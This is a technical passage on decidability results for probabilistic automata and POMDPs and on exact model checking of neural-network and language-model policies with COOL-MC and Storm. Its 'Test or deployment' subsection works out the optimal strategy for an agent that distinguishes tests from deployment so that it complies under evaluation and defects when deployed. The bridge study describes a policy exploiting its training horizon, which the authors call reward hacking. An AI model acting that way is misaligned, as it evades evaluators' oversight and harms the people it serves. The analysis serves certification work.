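The theorem's general estimate of the number of runs is very conservative. With this estimate, an error of 0.01 for the warehouse robot requires more than 1,100 random choices. Counting the robot's runs directly, at most one for each m, reduces N to 27, and the probability actually lost is already below 0.01 at N = 8. Anyone using the method would therefore want to count the runs of their particular model.

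Chadha, Sistla and Viswanathan (2018) reach the same conclusion by a different method in *Approximating Probabilistic Automata by Regular Languages*. They show that a finite automaton without probabilities can separate the words above the upper threshold from those below the lower one, and that the value can therefore be approximated.

### Comparing two systems

A certifier may want to know whether an updated controller is ever riskier than the old one. This is the *containment* problem, which asks whether automaton A's acceptance probability is at most automaton B's for every word. Emptiness is the special case in which B accepts every word with probability 1/2, so containment is also undecidable for linearly ambiguous automata and for classes that allow more ambiguity.

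Daviaud and colleagues show that containment is decidable if A is finitely ambiguous and B is unambiguous. If A is unambiguous and B is finitely ambiguous, their algorithm depends on an unproved conjecture. They leave open the case where both are finitely ambiguous but neither is unambiguous.

One of their examples shows where number theory comes in. Suppose a word repeats one loop x times and another y times. In A, each loop has probability 1/6. B has two runs, which start with probabilities p and 1 − p. The two loops have probabilities 1/12 and 1/2 on the first run, and 1/3 and 1/18 on the second. A is riskier than B if

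p·(1/12)ˣ·(1/2)ʸ + (1 − p)·(1/3)ˣ·(1/18)ʸ < (1/6)ˣ·(1/6)ʸ.

Dividing by the right-hand side and writing t for 3ʸ/2ˣ gives p·t + (1 − p)/t < 1, which holds when t lies strictly between 1 and (1 − p)/p. For p = 1/2 no such t exists, so A is never riskier. For any other p, some x and y satisfy the inequality, but they may be large. For p = 0.49, the first solution is x = 19 and y = 12, so a tester who tried up to ten repetitions of each loop would find nothing wrong.

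To handle such inequalities in general, the algorithm needs to decide whether statements about real numbers and the exponential function are true. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved that this is possible if *Schanuel's conjecture* is true. The conjecture limits the polynomial equations that can hold between numbers and their exponentials. *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* still described it as "widely open" in November 2026.

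### When there is only one letter

If the alphabet has one letter, words differ only in length, so the automaton is a Markov chain and the question is how high the probability of being in an accepting state gets at any single step. This is easy to answer when the accepting state is a bad state that the chain can never leave. The probability of being in that state never falls, so the value is the probability of ever reaching it, which can be found by solving linear equations. The question is harder when the chain can leave the accepting states, for example when we ask whether there is a moment at which a machine is overheated with probability at least 1/4.

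Bell and Semukhin (2021), in *Decision Questions for Probabilistic Automata on Small Alphabets*, explain why this is at least as hard as the *Skolem problem*, which asks whether a sequence ever reaches zero if each term is a fixed combination of the preceding ones, as in the Fibonacci numbers. The problem is almost ninety years old and was still open in November 2026, according to *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions* (2026). *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (2026) reports that there is an algorithm for sequences whose terms depend on at most four predecessors, but none is known for five or more. A strong conjecture about the gaps between prime numbers would yield an algorithm for any number of predecessors, but the algorithm would be impractical, and its answers could be wrong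 if the conjecture were false.

Limited ambiguity avoids the difficulty because, in a polynomially ambiguous one-letter automaton, each group of states that can reach one another forms a single cycle. Looking only at every d-th step, where d is a common multiple of the cycle lengths, removes the oscillations. Bell and Semukhin use this to decide emptiness in exponential time. A certifier who can accept a small error doesn't need the restriction on ambiguity, because the probabilities in any finite Markov chain settle into a repeating pattern and an algorithm can calculate how quickly.

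### Hierarchical and leaktight automata

In a *hierarchical* automaton, every state has a level. On each letter, at most one of the possible next states is on the current level, and any others are on higher levels, from which there is no way back down. The warehouse robot is hierarchical, with *lift* and *slip* on the lower level and *done* and *drop* on the upper one. A run can't branch without one of the branches moving up, so hierarchical automata are always polynomially ambiguous, and the gap theorem applies to them.

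Leaktight automata form a broader class than hierarchical ones, but the known algorithm for them answers a narrower question, whether the value is exactly 1. An automaton is *leaktight* if it has no *leaks*. A leak is a flow of probability between states that shrinks towards zero along a sequence of words but never stops, so enough repetitions could still move a significant amount of probability. *Deciding the value 1 problem for probabilistic leaktight automata* (Fijalkow, Gimbert and colleagues, 2015) gives an algorithm that ignores the size of the probabilities. It draws a graph of the possible moves for each letter, then repeatedly combines graphs or simulates endless repetition by deleting moves to states that the automaton would eventually leave. The process ends because there are finitely many graphs. The value is 1 if the start state leads only to accepting states in one of them.

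The algorithm never misses a leaktight automaton with value 1, but it can miss others. It can't distinguish the amplifier with x = 0.6, whose value is 1, from the one with x = 0.4, whose value is below 1, because both have the same possible moves. Even a correct "no" would be of little use to a certifier, because an automaton whose value is below 1 may still accept some word with probability 0.99.

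### Would a real agent qualify?

In Frozen Lake, a small game for testing reinforcement learning, an agent has to cross a grid of ice without falling into a hole. In the slippery version, a command moves the agent in the intended direction or one of the two perpendicular directions, each with probability 1/3. If the move would take it off the grid, it stays where it is. If the commands come from someone who can't see the grid, they are the letters of an automaton whose accepting states are the holes.

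In a cell with free cells to its left and right, an agent given the commands "up, up" may slip left and then right, or right and then left. Both runs return it to the same cell on the same word, so the automaton is exponentially ambiguous and the gap theorem does not cover it. On the standard four-by-four map, this happens in the second cell of the top row, which has a hole directly below it. The agent can also bump into the edge twice there, which gives a third run. Twenty *up*s therefore have at least 3¹⁰ = 59,049 runs from that cell back to itself, and after any of them, one *down* can move the agent into the hole.

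Ambiguity depends only on which moves are possible, so lowering the chance of slipping on the ice from one in three to one in a million would not change the automaton's class. The warehouse robot's automaton goes from linearly to exponentially ambiguous if a push occasionally does nothing and leaves the robot in *lift*, because "go, go" can then lead from *lift* back to *lift* either directly or by way of *slip*. After this change, the theorem no longer guarantees that the gap can be decided, but the robot isn't thereby dangerous or even hard to analyse, since assuming an observer who sees everything still gives an upper bound on the risk.

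A better model can sometimes restore the guarantee. For example, merging two random outcomes removes a source of ambiguity if the difference between them never affects what follows. *Factoring through monomial representations* (2024) proves that an algorithm can decide whether an automaton with numerical weights has a finitely or polynomially ambiguous equivalent, and can construct one if it exists. However, the new automaton's weights may not be probabilities, which the truncation argument requires.

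Agents qualify most easily when all their randomness occurs at the start. For example, a deterministic controller that faces one of twenty possible maps, each with deterministic rules, has at most twenty runs on any input. Systems in which every random event is irreversible also qualify, such as a machine whose parts can wear out but never recover, or a process that at each step either continues as planned or shuts down. A model with few random transitions may still not qualify, because a loop can use the same one repeatedly. Fijalkow, Gimbert and Oualhadj (2011), in *Deciding the Value 1 Problem of Probabilistic Leaktight Automata*, prove that the value-1 problem is undecidable even for automata with a single probabilistic transition.

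Most agents that act at random and then return to a standard state fall outside the class. For example, a chatbot that samples its replies and clears the conversation after each exchange is outside it because two different replies to the same message lead back to the same blank state. A chatbot that never clears the conversation never returns to an earlier state, but its number of possible states grows without limit. Capping the conversation's length makes the model finite, and the cap also makes the question decidable regardless of ambiguity.

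## Hidden-state environments that do not lose information

Unlike an operator who sends commands to a probabilistic automaton, most agents receive observations as they act. No algorithm can approximate the best chance of reaching a target in every POMDP, but algorithms can do so when the observations keep the agent from permanently losing information. In *revealing* POMDPs, the agent repeatedly learns the exact state. In *posterior-deterministic* POMDPs, an agent that knows the state at one point always knows it afterwards.

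### Beliefs and belief supports

The standard example is the Tiger problem, in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure is behind the other. The agent can open a door or listen for a growl. In the usual version, which *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) uses, the growl comes from the tiger's side with probability 0.85. *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (2023) uses the episodic variant as a test problem, where opening a door ends the game.

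After taking action a and observing o, the agent updates its belief b by Bayes' rule:

b′(q) = Σₚ b(p)·T(o, q | p, a) / (the sum of this numerator over all states q).

Here T(o, q | p, a) is the probability that taking action a in state p leads to state q and produces observation o. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so the rule multiplies the probability that the tiger is behind each door by the probability of hearing the growl if it is there, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

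| Growls heard | Belief that the tiger is on the left |
|---|---|
| none | 0.5 |
| left | 0.85 |
| left, left | 0.9698 |
| left, left, left | 0.9945 |
| left, left, right | 0.85 |

The agent's belief depends only on the difference between the numbers of left and right growls, and each extra growl multiplies the odds by 17/3. Since the difference can be any whole number, the agent can reach infinitely many beliefs.

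A POMDP becomes a fully observable MDP if we treat its beliefs as states, but the usual MDP algorithms need finitely many states. Stopping after a fixed number of steps leaves finitely many beliefs, but for POMDPs in general no algorithm can work out how many steps are enough.

The *support* of a belief is the set of states to which it gives a positive probability. A POMDP with n states has at most 2ⁿ − 1 supports, so an MDP over supports is finite. But it does not record how likely each state is. In the Tiger problem, the support is {left, right} after any number of growls, whether the agent is undecided or almost certain where the tiger is.

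### What is decidable without restrictions

With a short finite horizon, the planning problem is decidable but PSPACE-complete. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* that it is only NP-complete if the agent receives no observations.

Without a horizon, deciding whether some strategy reaches a target with probability exactly 1 is EXPTIME-complete, which means that exponential time is enough and polynomial time provably isn't. The answer depends only on supports. Requirements about behaviour that never ends are harder. There are three standard kinds:

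- A *Büchi* objective requires the system to visit marked states infinitely often.
- A *co-Büchi* objective requires it to visit marked states only finitely often.
- A *parity* objective gives each state a number, its priority, and requires the highest priority that occurs infinitely often to be even.

Parity objectives include the other two and can express every property in linear temporal logic, a common specification language. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013), in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, map out which questions are decidable:

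| Objective | Probability 1, any memory | Positive probability, any memory | Either question, finite memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Büchi | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |
| Co-Büchi | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Parity | undecidable | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |

An example adapted from Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues' *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) shows why memory matters. A machine that gives no signals starts cold, and each *wait* warms it up with probability 1/2. A *commit* succeeds and leaves the machine cold again if it was warm, but breaks it forever if it was cold. The objective is to succeed infinitely often. A controller that always waits seven times before committing has a 1/128 chance of breaking the machine in each round, so it eventually breaks it with probability 1. A controller that waits seven times in the first round, eight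 in the second and so on has a 98.4% chance of never breaking it, but needs an unlimited counter.

Questions about a probability threshold between 0 and 1 are undecidable for all three objectives, even with finite memory. Limiting memory doesn't help with reachability because finite-memory strategies can come as close as desired to the best value, as Fijalkow and colleagues point out. Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) similarly prove in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* that if any policy avoids the bad states with a probability above a threshold, some finite-memory policy does too. Their tool searches for such a policy by generalising the actions suggested by a sampling-based planner to a finite controller. A model checker then certifies the controller or returns a counterexample. The search can succeed on hard models, but it may run forever when no suitable policy exists.

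### When the state keeps coming to light

*Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) defines two versions of the revealing property. A POMDP is *weakly revealing* if, under every strategy, the agent can deduce the exact state infinitely often with probability 1. One example is a system that keeps resetting at random and signals each reset. A POMDP is *strongly revealing* if every possible transition can also occur with a signal that identifies the new state. The Tiger problem becomes strongly revealing if the outcome of opening a door is visible and each listen has a small chance of showing where the tiger is.

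The algorithm solves the finite MDP over belief supports, giving each support the highest priority of any state in it. Without revelation, this can give the wrong answer. Suppose a system with no signals starts in a good state with priority 2 and is certain to end up stuck in a bad state with priority 1. The support soon becomes {good, bad} and stays that way, so its priority remains 2 and the support MDP meets the objective even though the real system fails. Revelation prevents this because, under a suitable strategy, if a support recurs forever, the system visits each of its states infinitely often.

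With strong revelation, the method correctly decides in exponential time whether a given parity objective can hold with probability 1. With weak revelation, it works for priorities 0, 1 and 2, which cover Büchi and co-Büchi objectives, but the problem is undecidable for priorities 1, 2 and 3. The stretch between two revelations can be arbitrarily long, so an agent may wait longer in each round before taking a risk, as with the cold machine. Belly and colleagues place a probabilistic automaton in that stretch. The agent can then succeed with probability 1 exactly when the automaton has value 1, and no algorithm can decide whether it does.

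Asadi and colleagues extend the strongly revealing case from meeting an objective with certainty to the best probability of meeting it. They show that an algorithm can approximate this probability in exponential time for any parity objective, including reachability. They also prove that an optimal policy always exists, so an agent that can get arbitrarily close to probability 1 can also reach probability 1.

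In a POMDP with |S| states and |A| actions, let δ be the smallest positive transition probability. The proof for reachability starts from an optimal policy under which the agent, from any belief, has a chance of at least δ²(δ/|A|)^|S| of learning for certain within |S| + 2 steps that it has reached the target or never can. The chance that it still doesn't know therefore shrinks geometrically, so a finite horizon is enough. The algorithm then computes values on a grid of beliefs, rounding each new belief to a nearby grid point.

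The general bound is loose. Suppose each listen in the Tiger problem reveals the tiger with probability 0.01. For an error of 0.01, the formula gives a horizon of about 2 × 10^15 steps, although 459 listens reveal the tiger with probability 0.99. Bovy and colleagues prove that the finite-horizon problem remains PSPACE-hard for revealing POMDPs, because there is always some chance that no state is revealed before the horizon ends, and the policy has to handle that case too.

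A certifier can also use this result on POMDPs that reveal nothing, by adding a small chance of revealing the state at every step. Belly and colleagues call this an "optimistic" semantics. An attacker can ignore the extra signals, so if no strategy achieves an objective with probability 1 in the altered model, none does in the original. For the same reason, the attacker's best chance in the altered model is an upper bound on their best chance in the original. This bound may be loose. In the hidden-coin game, if the guesser may wait as long as they like, even a one-in-a-million chance of revelation per step raises their chance of winning from 1/2 to 1.

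### When a known state stays known

In a posterior-deterministic POMDP, the current state, action and observation allow at most one next state. Transitions and observations can still be random. All of the agent's uncertainty about the current state comes from not knowing the initial state, and the belief support never grows. The episodic Tiger problem belongs to this class because the tiger stays put while the agent listens. The classic version is not posterior-deterministic because opening a door starts a new round with the tiger behind a random door, so a known position becomes unknown again.

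Fijalkow and colleagues prove that an algorithm can approximate the best probability of reaching a target in any posterior-deterministic POMDP, to any precision. The algorithm builds a tree with the initial belief at the root and branches for each action and each resulting observation. Counting unresolved branches as failures gives a lower bound on the value, and counting them as successes gives an upper bound. In the episodic Tiger problem, where the target is the treasure, a plain tree gives these bounds:

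| Listens explored | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.939 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.973 | 1 |

The upper bound stays at 1 at every depth because the agent can always listen once more. Here that happens to be correct, since enough listening brings the chance of success as close to 1 as desired. But if the treasure room were empty one time in ten, the true value would be 0.9 and the upper bound would still be 1. The algorithm therefore adds three rules.

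**Split.** The agent can listen forever without changing the support, and the growls have different probabilities for the two tiger positions, so it can learn the position with as much confidence as it likes before opening a door. The algorithm replaces the endless listening with one branch for each position, weighted by the current belief. When the room is sometimes empty, this immediately gives ½ · 0.9 + ½ · 0.9 = 0.9.

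If the doors are soundproof, the agent learns nothing by listening. In such a case, it can reach only finitely many beliefs without exiting, so the algorithm compares the possible exits. Here the exits are opening the left door and opening the right door, each with a value of 0.5.

The algorithm drops any state whose probability is below ε/(2n), where ε is the permitted error and n is the number of states. Suppose a tiger on the left growls half the time and a tiger on the right never does. A growl proves that the tiger is on the left, but no number of silent listens can rule that out. If both sides are equally likely at first, the probability that the tiger is on the left after seven silent listens is 1/129, or about 0.008. With four states and a permitted error of 0.1, the limit is 0.0125, so the algorithm drops "left".

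Each split or cut removes at least one state from the support. Since supports never grow, a branch can contain at most n − 1 of these steps. The number of exits is harder to bound because the agent may leave a situation and later return to an equivalent one. The proof shows that, whatever actions the agent chooses, some fixed share of the probability reaches a split, a cut or a known outcome within 2ⁿ⁺¹ levels of the tree. Otherwise the agent could stay in a larger set of supports than the one it left, which is impossible because the algorithm always uses the largest such set. The unresolved probability therefore shrinks geometrically until the bounds are within ε of each other.

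The running time may be triply exponential, and nobody knows whether a faster algorithm exists. For the episodic Tiger problem with an error of 0.01, the general formula requires a tree about 10^123 levels deep, although the split rule solves the problem at the root. Storm's lower and upper bounds agreed for the fruit game, but they are not guaranteed to converge in general.

The value describes the best possible strategy, and a particular agent may do much worse. In *Belief-State Engine* (2026), two language-model agents played the Tiger problem. One kept a written belief and the other did not, but both opened a door on the first turn of every episode. They relied on one reading from an 85%-accurate sensor and succeeded 80% of the time.

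### Several possible environments

A *multiple-environment MDP* is a finite list of MDPs with the same states and actions. The agent sees the state but not which MDP it is in. Jean-François Raskin and Ocan Sankur introduced the model in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014). If the environment is drawn at the start from a known distribution, the *prior*, the model is a posterior-deterministic POMDP whose hidden part never changes.

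For this special case, *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) gives a method that approximates the best probability of meeting any parity objective using at most exponential memory. Polynomial memory is enough if the input probabilities are written in unary, as tally marks. The method drops an environment whenever the evidence has ruled it out or made it very unlikely.

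They also handle the case where an adversary chooses the environment, so the agent needs a strategy that works in all of them. The best guarantee equals the lowest value over all priors. For the simpler task of reaching a target with probability 1 in every environment, *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023) gives an algorithm that outperformed general POMDP methods on a broad set of benchmarks.

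### Test or deployment

The following example is the author's own, and its numbers are invented. An agent has a job that is either a test or a real deployment, with probability 1/2 each. This never changes during the job, and the agent can't see it directly. The agent can do three things:

- **Read a document.** The document looks natural with probability 0.8 in deployment and 0.2 in a test. Each time the agent reads, there is a 10% chance that the job ends without harm.
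- **Defect.** In deployment, this causes harm. In a test, the evaluators notice and withdraw the agent.
- **Comply.** In deployment, this ends the job safely. In a test, the evaluators release the agent, which then knows that it is deployed. It can defect after release, but monitoring stops half of such attempts.

The bad state is *harm*. An agent trying to cause harm would defect in deployment and comply in a test, so it benefits from telling them apart. If it never reads, its best choice is to defect immediately, which causes harm with probability 0.5. Knowing from the start whether it was in a test or in deployment would let it raise that probability to ½ · 1 + ½ · ½ = 0.75.

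The lower bound is the value when the agent must choose between defecting and complying after its last permitted document. The upper bound is the value when it learns the truth at that point without reading another document. The exact value lies between these bounds and can be computed with a tree of beliefs.

| Documents explored | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 1 | 0.540 | 0.675 |
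| 2 | 0.554 | 0.608 |
| 4 | 0.561 | 0.569 |
| 6 | 0.562 | 0.564 |

The bounds converge to 0.5625. The best strategy for causing harm is to defect as soon as natural-looking documents lead by one and to comply once artificial-looking ones lead by two.

This value is an upper bound for every policy in the model, including any neural network, regardless of its training or memory size. A certifier can use the bound without inspecting the policy. A particular policy may be far safer. For example, one that always complies and never defects after release causes no harm.

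If reading carried no risk of ending the job, the split rule would raise the ceiling to 0.75, the same as if the agent knew the truth. If test documents looked exactly like real ones, the exit rule would lower it to 0.5. In this model, realistic tests therefore reduce the ceiling by at most 0.25, and any further reduction has to come from better monitoring or from limiting what the agent can do.

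The numbers in the model also have to be right. Bordais and Raskin prove that changing the prior can't change the value by more than the amount of probability moved. If the true chance of deployment is 0.6 instead of 0.5, the ceiling is at most 0.6625. With no information about the prior, the ceiling is 1, because an agent that is certain to be in deployment can defect immediately. The theorem does not cover an environment missing from the list, such as a test whose documents follow a different pattern.

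### Which systems qualify

Neither class contains the other:

| System | Strongly revealing | Posterior-deterministic |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic Tiger problem | no | yes |
| Classic Tiger problem | no | no |
| Vehicle that drifts unseen but may get an exact position fix at any step | yes | no |
| Test or deployment | no | yes |
| Warehouse robot operated without a camera | no | no |

The revealing property excludes hidden facts that the agent can only guess at, such as a user's intentions or a flaw in a sealed component. Posterior determinism allows such facts but excludes random changes that produce no observable sign. For example, it excludes models in which a part may wear out undetected or a person may move while out of sight. In the test-or-deployment model, it allows a visible release after the test, but not a test that might turn into deployment without any sign.

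For excluded systems, a certifier can still use the upper bound for an agent that sees everything. In the test-or-deployment example, that bound is 0.75 instead of 0.5625.

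## Exact checking of trained policies on finite tasks

Applying a trained policy to an MDP produces a Markov chain, and solving the chain's equations gives the risk. The open-source tool COOL-MC (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) does this for neural network policies. It connects OpenAI Gym, a library of training tasks, to the model checker Storm.

### From a network to a Markov chain

The user first writes the task as an MDP in PRISM, a modelling language that Storm and several other model checkers can read. The warehouse robot takes only a few lines:

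```
mdp
module robot
  s : [0..3] init 0;  // 0 lift, 1 slip, 2 done, 3 drop
  [push]  s=0  -> 0.48:(s'=2) + 0.5:(s'=1) + 0.02:(s'=3);
  [retry] s=1  -> 0.8:(s'=0) + 0.2:(s'=3);
  [help]  s=1  -> 1:(s'=2);
  [wait]  s>=2 -> 1:(s'=s);
endmodule
label "drop" = s=3;
```

Each command names an action, the condition under which it is available, and the probability of each new value of s.

COOL-MC then starts in state 0 and runs the network on it. The only available action is *push*, so the tool adds states 1, 2 and 3 with the probabilities from that line. In state 1 it runs the network again. If the network picks *help*, the tool adds the transition to state 2 and ignores the *retry* line. States 2 and 3 lead only to themselves, so the chain is complete. COOL-MC passes it to Storm with a property such as P≤0.05 [F "drop"], and Storm returns a probability of 0.02, which satisfies the bound.

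These studies call such results "exact" because Storm computes them from the whole chain instead of estimating them from sampled runs. The results still contain a small numerical error. Volk and colleagues give Storm's default precision as 10⁻⁶. When they loosened it to 0.1, the computed chance of winning the fruit game was 0.58 instead of 0.63.

COOL-MC needs only the network's output for each state, so the architecture doesn't matter. A larger network takes longer to evaluate but doesn't enlarge the chain. The amount of computation depends on how many states the policy can reach. Three case studies from 2026 show how much this number varies: *COOL-MC* (2026) on ordering blood platelets for hospitals, *COOL-MC* (2026) on maintaining bridges, and *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026). The taxi and collision tasks below come from the original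 2022 paper.

| Task | States in the full MDP | States the policy can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering platelets | 1,684,220 | 5,209 |
| Driving a taxi | 8,576 | 252 |
| Maintaining three bridges | 156,579 | 27,856 |
| Avoiding collisions on an 11×11 grid | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 |
| Treating sepsis | 717 | 717 |

Even when the policy reaches nearly every state, its chain has fewer transitions than the full MDP because it contains only one action per state. On a 10×10 collision grid, Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP, which has 119 million transitions, but could check a trained policy's chain, which has 29 million.

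### Policies that act at random

Many trained networks output a probability for each action and then draw one at random. The first version of COOL-MC always followed the most likely action. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, include every action, weighted by the probability π(a | s) that the policy picks it:

P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · T(s, a, s′),

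where T(s, a, s′) is the MDP's own transition probability. If the network picks *up* with probability 0.3, and *up* leads to a certain cell with probability 0.2, this adds 0.06 to the chance of moving to that cell.

Checking only a policy's likeliest actions can give the opposite of the right answer. In a task based on the Atari game Crazy Climber, a climber has to dodge falling objects. The probability of ever being hit was 0 if the climber took only the likeliest actions, but 1 under the actual policy. The property has no step limit, so a small chance of a bad move that keeps recurring brings the probability of a hit to 1.

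Including every action increased the Crazy Climber chain from 8,192 to 40,960 states, the same number as the full MDP, and the run time from about two and a half minutes to 22 minutes. The chain no longer saves any states because a network that gives every action a positive probability can reach every state that any policy can reach. Gross (2025) found the same effect in *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* when comparing quantum circuits with ordinary networks. On each task, the chains for the two kinds of policy had the same size and differed only in their probabilities.

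### Faults that the training score hides

In the bridge study, a network decides each year how much maintenance each of three bridges gets, for 20 years. A bridge fails with probability 0.0355 under this policy, although the full MDP has a policy under which none ever fails. The researchers suspected that the network neglects the bridges towards the end because failures after year 20 had not counted in training. When they altered the network's input so that the year always read 16 to 19 and rebuilt the chain, the failure probability rose to 0.0754. When they used the years of an earlier budget period, it stayed at the original level. They classify this behavior as a form of reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score by exploiting a gap in how the score is defined.

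With the sepsis network choosing treatments, patients in the model survive with probability 0.8751, the highest that any policy can achieve. Gross also tested which of the 47 inputs influenced the network's choices, and in 93.4% of states the most important one was the dose of fluids given in the previous four hours. The network may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose largely regardless of the patient's condition. This works in the model but could fail for patients whom the model doesn't represent.

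For a task small enough to solve completely, Storm can also compute the best policy directly, and a trained network may be much worse. With the platelet network, stock runs out within 200 steps with probability 0.029, compared with practically zero under the best policy. Training a network and then checking it makes more sense when the full MDP is too large to solve, or when the policy must also handle inputs outside the model.

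### Language models as policies

The same procedure works if a language model chooses the actions. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) insert each state into a fixed prompt, and a parser reads the action from the model's reply. If the parser finds no valid action, it can substitute a default. The result therefore applies to the prompt, model and parser together, so rewording the prompt creates a new policy that needs its own check.

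They tested five open-weight models, all small enough to run on one computer, on three tasks:

- In **Taxi**, the car must not run out of fuel.
- In **Frozen Lake**, the slippery grid game described earlier, the agent must not fall into the water. The prompt gave the positions of the holes and explained the slipping.
- In **Stock Market**, a trader must not lose all its money and shares.

The table shows the probability of the bad outcome. The last row is a neural network trained on the task by reinforcement learning.

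| Policy | Out of fuel | In the water | Bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | timed out |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained network | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

On the ice task, four of the language models do little better than an agent that picks every direction at random. Solving the equations shows that such an agent ends in the water with probability 0.986. The trained network reaches the goal with probability 0.82, and Gross used Storm to show that no policy can exceed 0.822.

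The chains were small. In Taxi, the language models reached between 6 and 11 states, each with a single successor, so the probability being checked could only be 0 or 1. In Frozen Lake, the four models that fell into a hole reached all 17 states, while the trained network reached 14. The stock-market chains had between 48 and 691 states.

Waiting for the models' replies took up most of the run time. Four of the models needed between half a second and 14 seconds for Frozen Lake. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, took more than four hours for 17 states, and it exceeded the five-hour limit on the stock market task.

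### Safe because it goes nowhere

Mistral's policy on Frozen Lake reaches only four states, and every route from the start to the goal passes through at least seven cells. The agent can therefore never reach the goal, even though its 0 looks like the best result in that column.

The only behaviour on this map consistent with the numbers is choosing *up* in every cell of the top row. The edge of the grid blocks the move, and slips only carry the agent left or right along a row with no holes, so it wanders there forever. Its probability of falling into the water is 0, which satisfies the property "falls into the water with probability at most 0.05".

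The zeros for the other tasks need the same caution. A trader who never buys anything can't go bankrupt, and the Taxi prompt mentioned the fuel and the filling station but not the passengers.

As with the robot that never leaves its charger, an "until" property repairs the specification:

P≥0.8 [¬water U goal].

The idle agent now fails and the trained network passes:

| Policy | Falls in | Reaches the goal safely | Neither, ever |
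|---|---|---|---|
| Always *up* | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Random moves | 0.986 | 0.014 | 0 |
| Trained network | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0 |

Computing both probabilities distinguishes an agent that stands still from one that always drowns, since both score 0 on the "until" property. If the agent stands still, a certifier may be able to fix the problem by improving the prompt. The property also allows any amount of delay, so the "until" needs a step limit if speed matters.

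The "until" operator can also distinguish between kinds of failure. In the platelet study, stock runs out with probability 0.029, and the probability that it stays at five units or more until it runs out is 0.015. Roughly half of all shortages therefore happen without a period of low stock in which staff could react.

### Networks whose weights a language model wrote

In November 2026, Gross combined Storm with *weight-space programming*, in which a language model writes the weights of a small neural network as plain numbers, without any training. This is possible because simple rules translate directly into weights. A common type of neuron computes relu(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. For a whole number *fuel*, the expression

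relu(fuel − 3) − relu(fuel − 4)

equals 1 if there are at least four units of fuel and 0 if there are fewer. If g₁ and g₂ are two such conditions, relu(g₁ + g₂ − 1) is 1 only when both hold.

The language model receives the PRISM code, the property and a description of the task, and writes a first network. In an optional second step, it receives the states where the network's choice is not optimal and edits the weights. Finally, COOL-MC checks the network. If the property fails, the language model receives the computed probability and some sample decisions, and tries again.

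Gross ran this with two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, three times each on Frozen Lake, a taxi task with two passengers to deliver, and the stock market task. All 18 runs reached the best possible probability with the first network. That probability is 0.822 for Frozen Lake and 1 for the other two tasks. Frozen Lake is a well-known benchmark, so the models may have seen good policies for it.

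A harder requirement showed why the final check matters. The taxi had to deliver both passengers and, until then, never carry one with fewer than four units of fuel:

P≥1 [¬(passenger ∧ fuel < 4) U jobs_done = 2].

In one run, the first network chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states but met the requirement with probability 1. The second step raised its accuracy to 98.4%, but the probability fell to 0. One round of feedback from the model checker restored the probability to 1. Accuracy counts all states equally, including those the taxi never visits. The first network met the requirement because its errors were off the taxi's route, while the second failed because of a few errors on the route. All six runs with this requirement ended with a network that satisfied it.

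A verified property can also stop holding when the task grows slightly. Gross took the six taxi networks written for two deliveries and checked them on three. Four succeeded with probability 1 and two with probability 0. The two-delivery check couldn't have revealed the two failures, because the faulty decisions come after the second delivery, when that task is over.

### What limits the method

**Memory.** COOL-MC handles only memoryless policies. Each prompt to the language models above included the current state but none of the model's earlier moves, whereas some agents keep a growing record of their work. The user can add history to the state as extra variables, but each yes-or-no fact may double the number of states.

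**Fixed seeds.** A language model normally draws its words at random. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb's software didn't give access to the word probabilities, so they fixed the random seed to make the same prompt always produce the same reply. They therefore certified one deterministic version of the model, and a different seed could produce a different chain. Checking the generated text token by token can take the word probabilities into account.

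Someone has to write the MDP that serves as the world model. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) points out that many people who train agents don't know PRISM. A realistic task also contains many details that don't affect safety, and it takes skill to identify them and leave them out. The paper's software generates PRISM models automatically, but only for a family of grid-world tasks. Volk and colleagues describe a library that lets users define the MDP in Python instead.

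The model can also be wrong. COOL-MC lets the user train a policy in one environment and check it in another. According to the original paper, it assumes no formal relation between the two. The sepsis model comes from about 17,000 patient records from 2001 to 2012, so its survival probabilities reflect the medical practice of that time. Exact checking also requires discrete states and actions, so a controller with continuous positions and speeds needs other methods.

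**State explosion.** The largest chain that Storm successfully checked in these studies was for the 11×11 collision grid, with 1,771,561 states and 52 million transitions. On a laptop with 8 GB of memory, COOL-MC took 65 minutes to build the chain and Storm took five minutes to check it. For the 12×12 grid, COOL-MC built a chain of almost three million states, but the check failed.

The agent and the two obstacles can each be in any cell, so a grid with side n has n⁶ states, and a 20×20 grid would have 64 million. More memory would allow larger grids, but doubling the side multiplies the number of states by 64.

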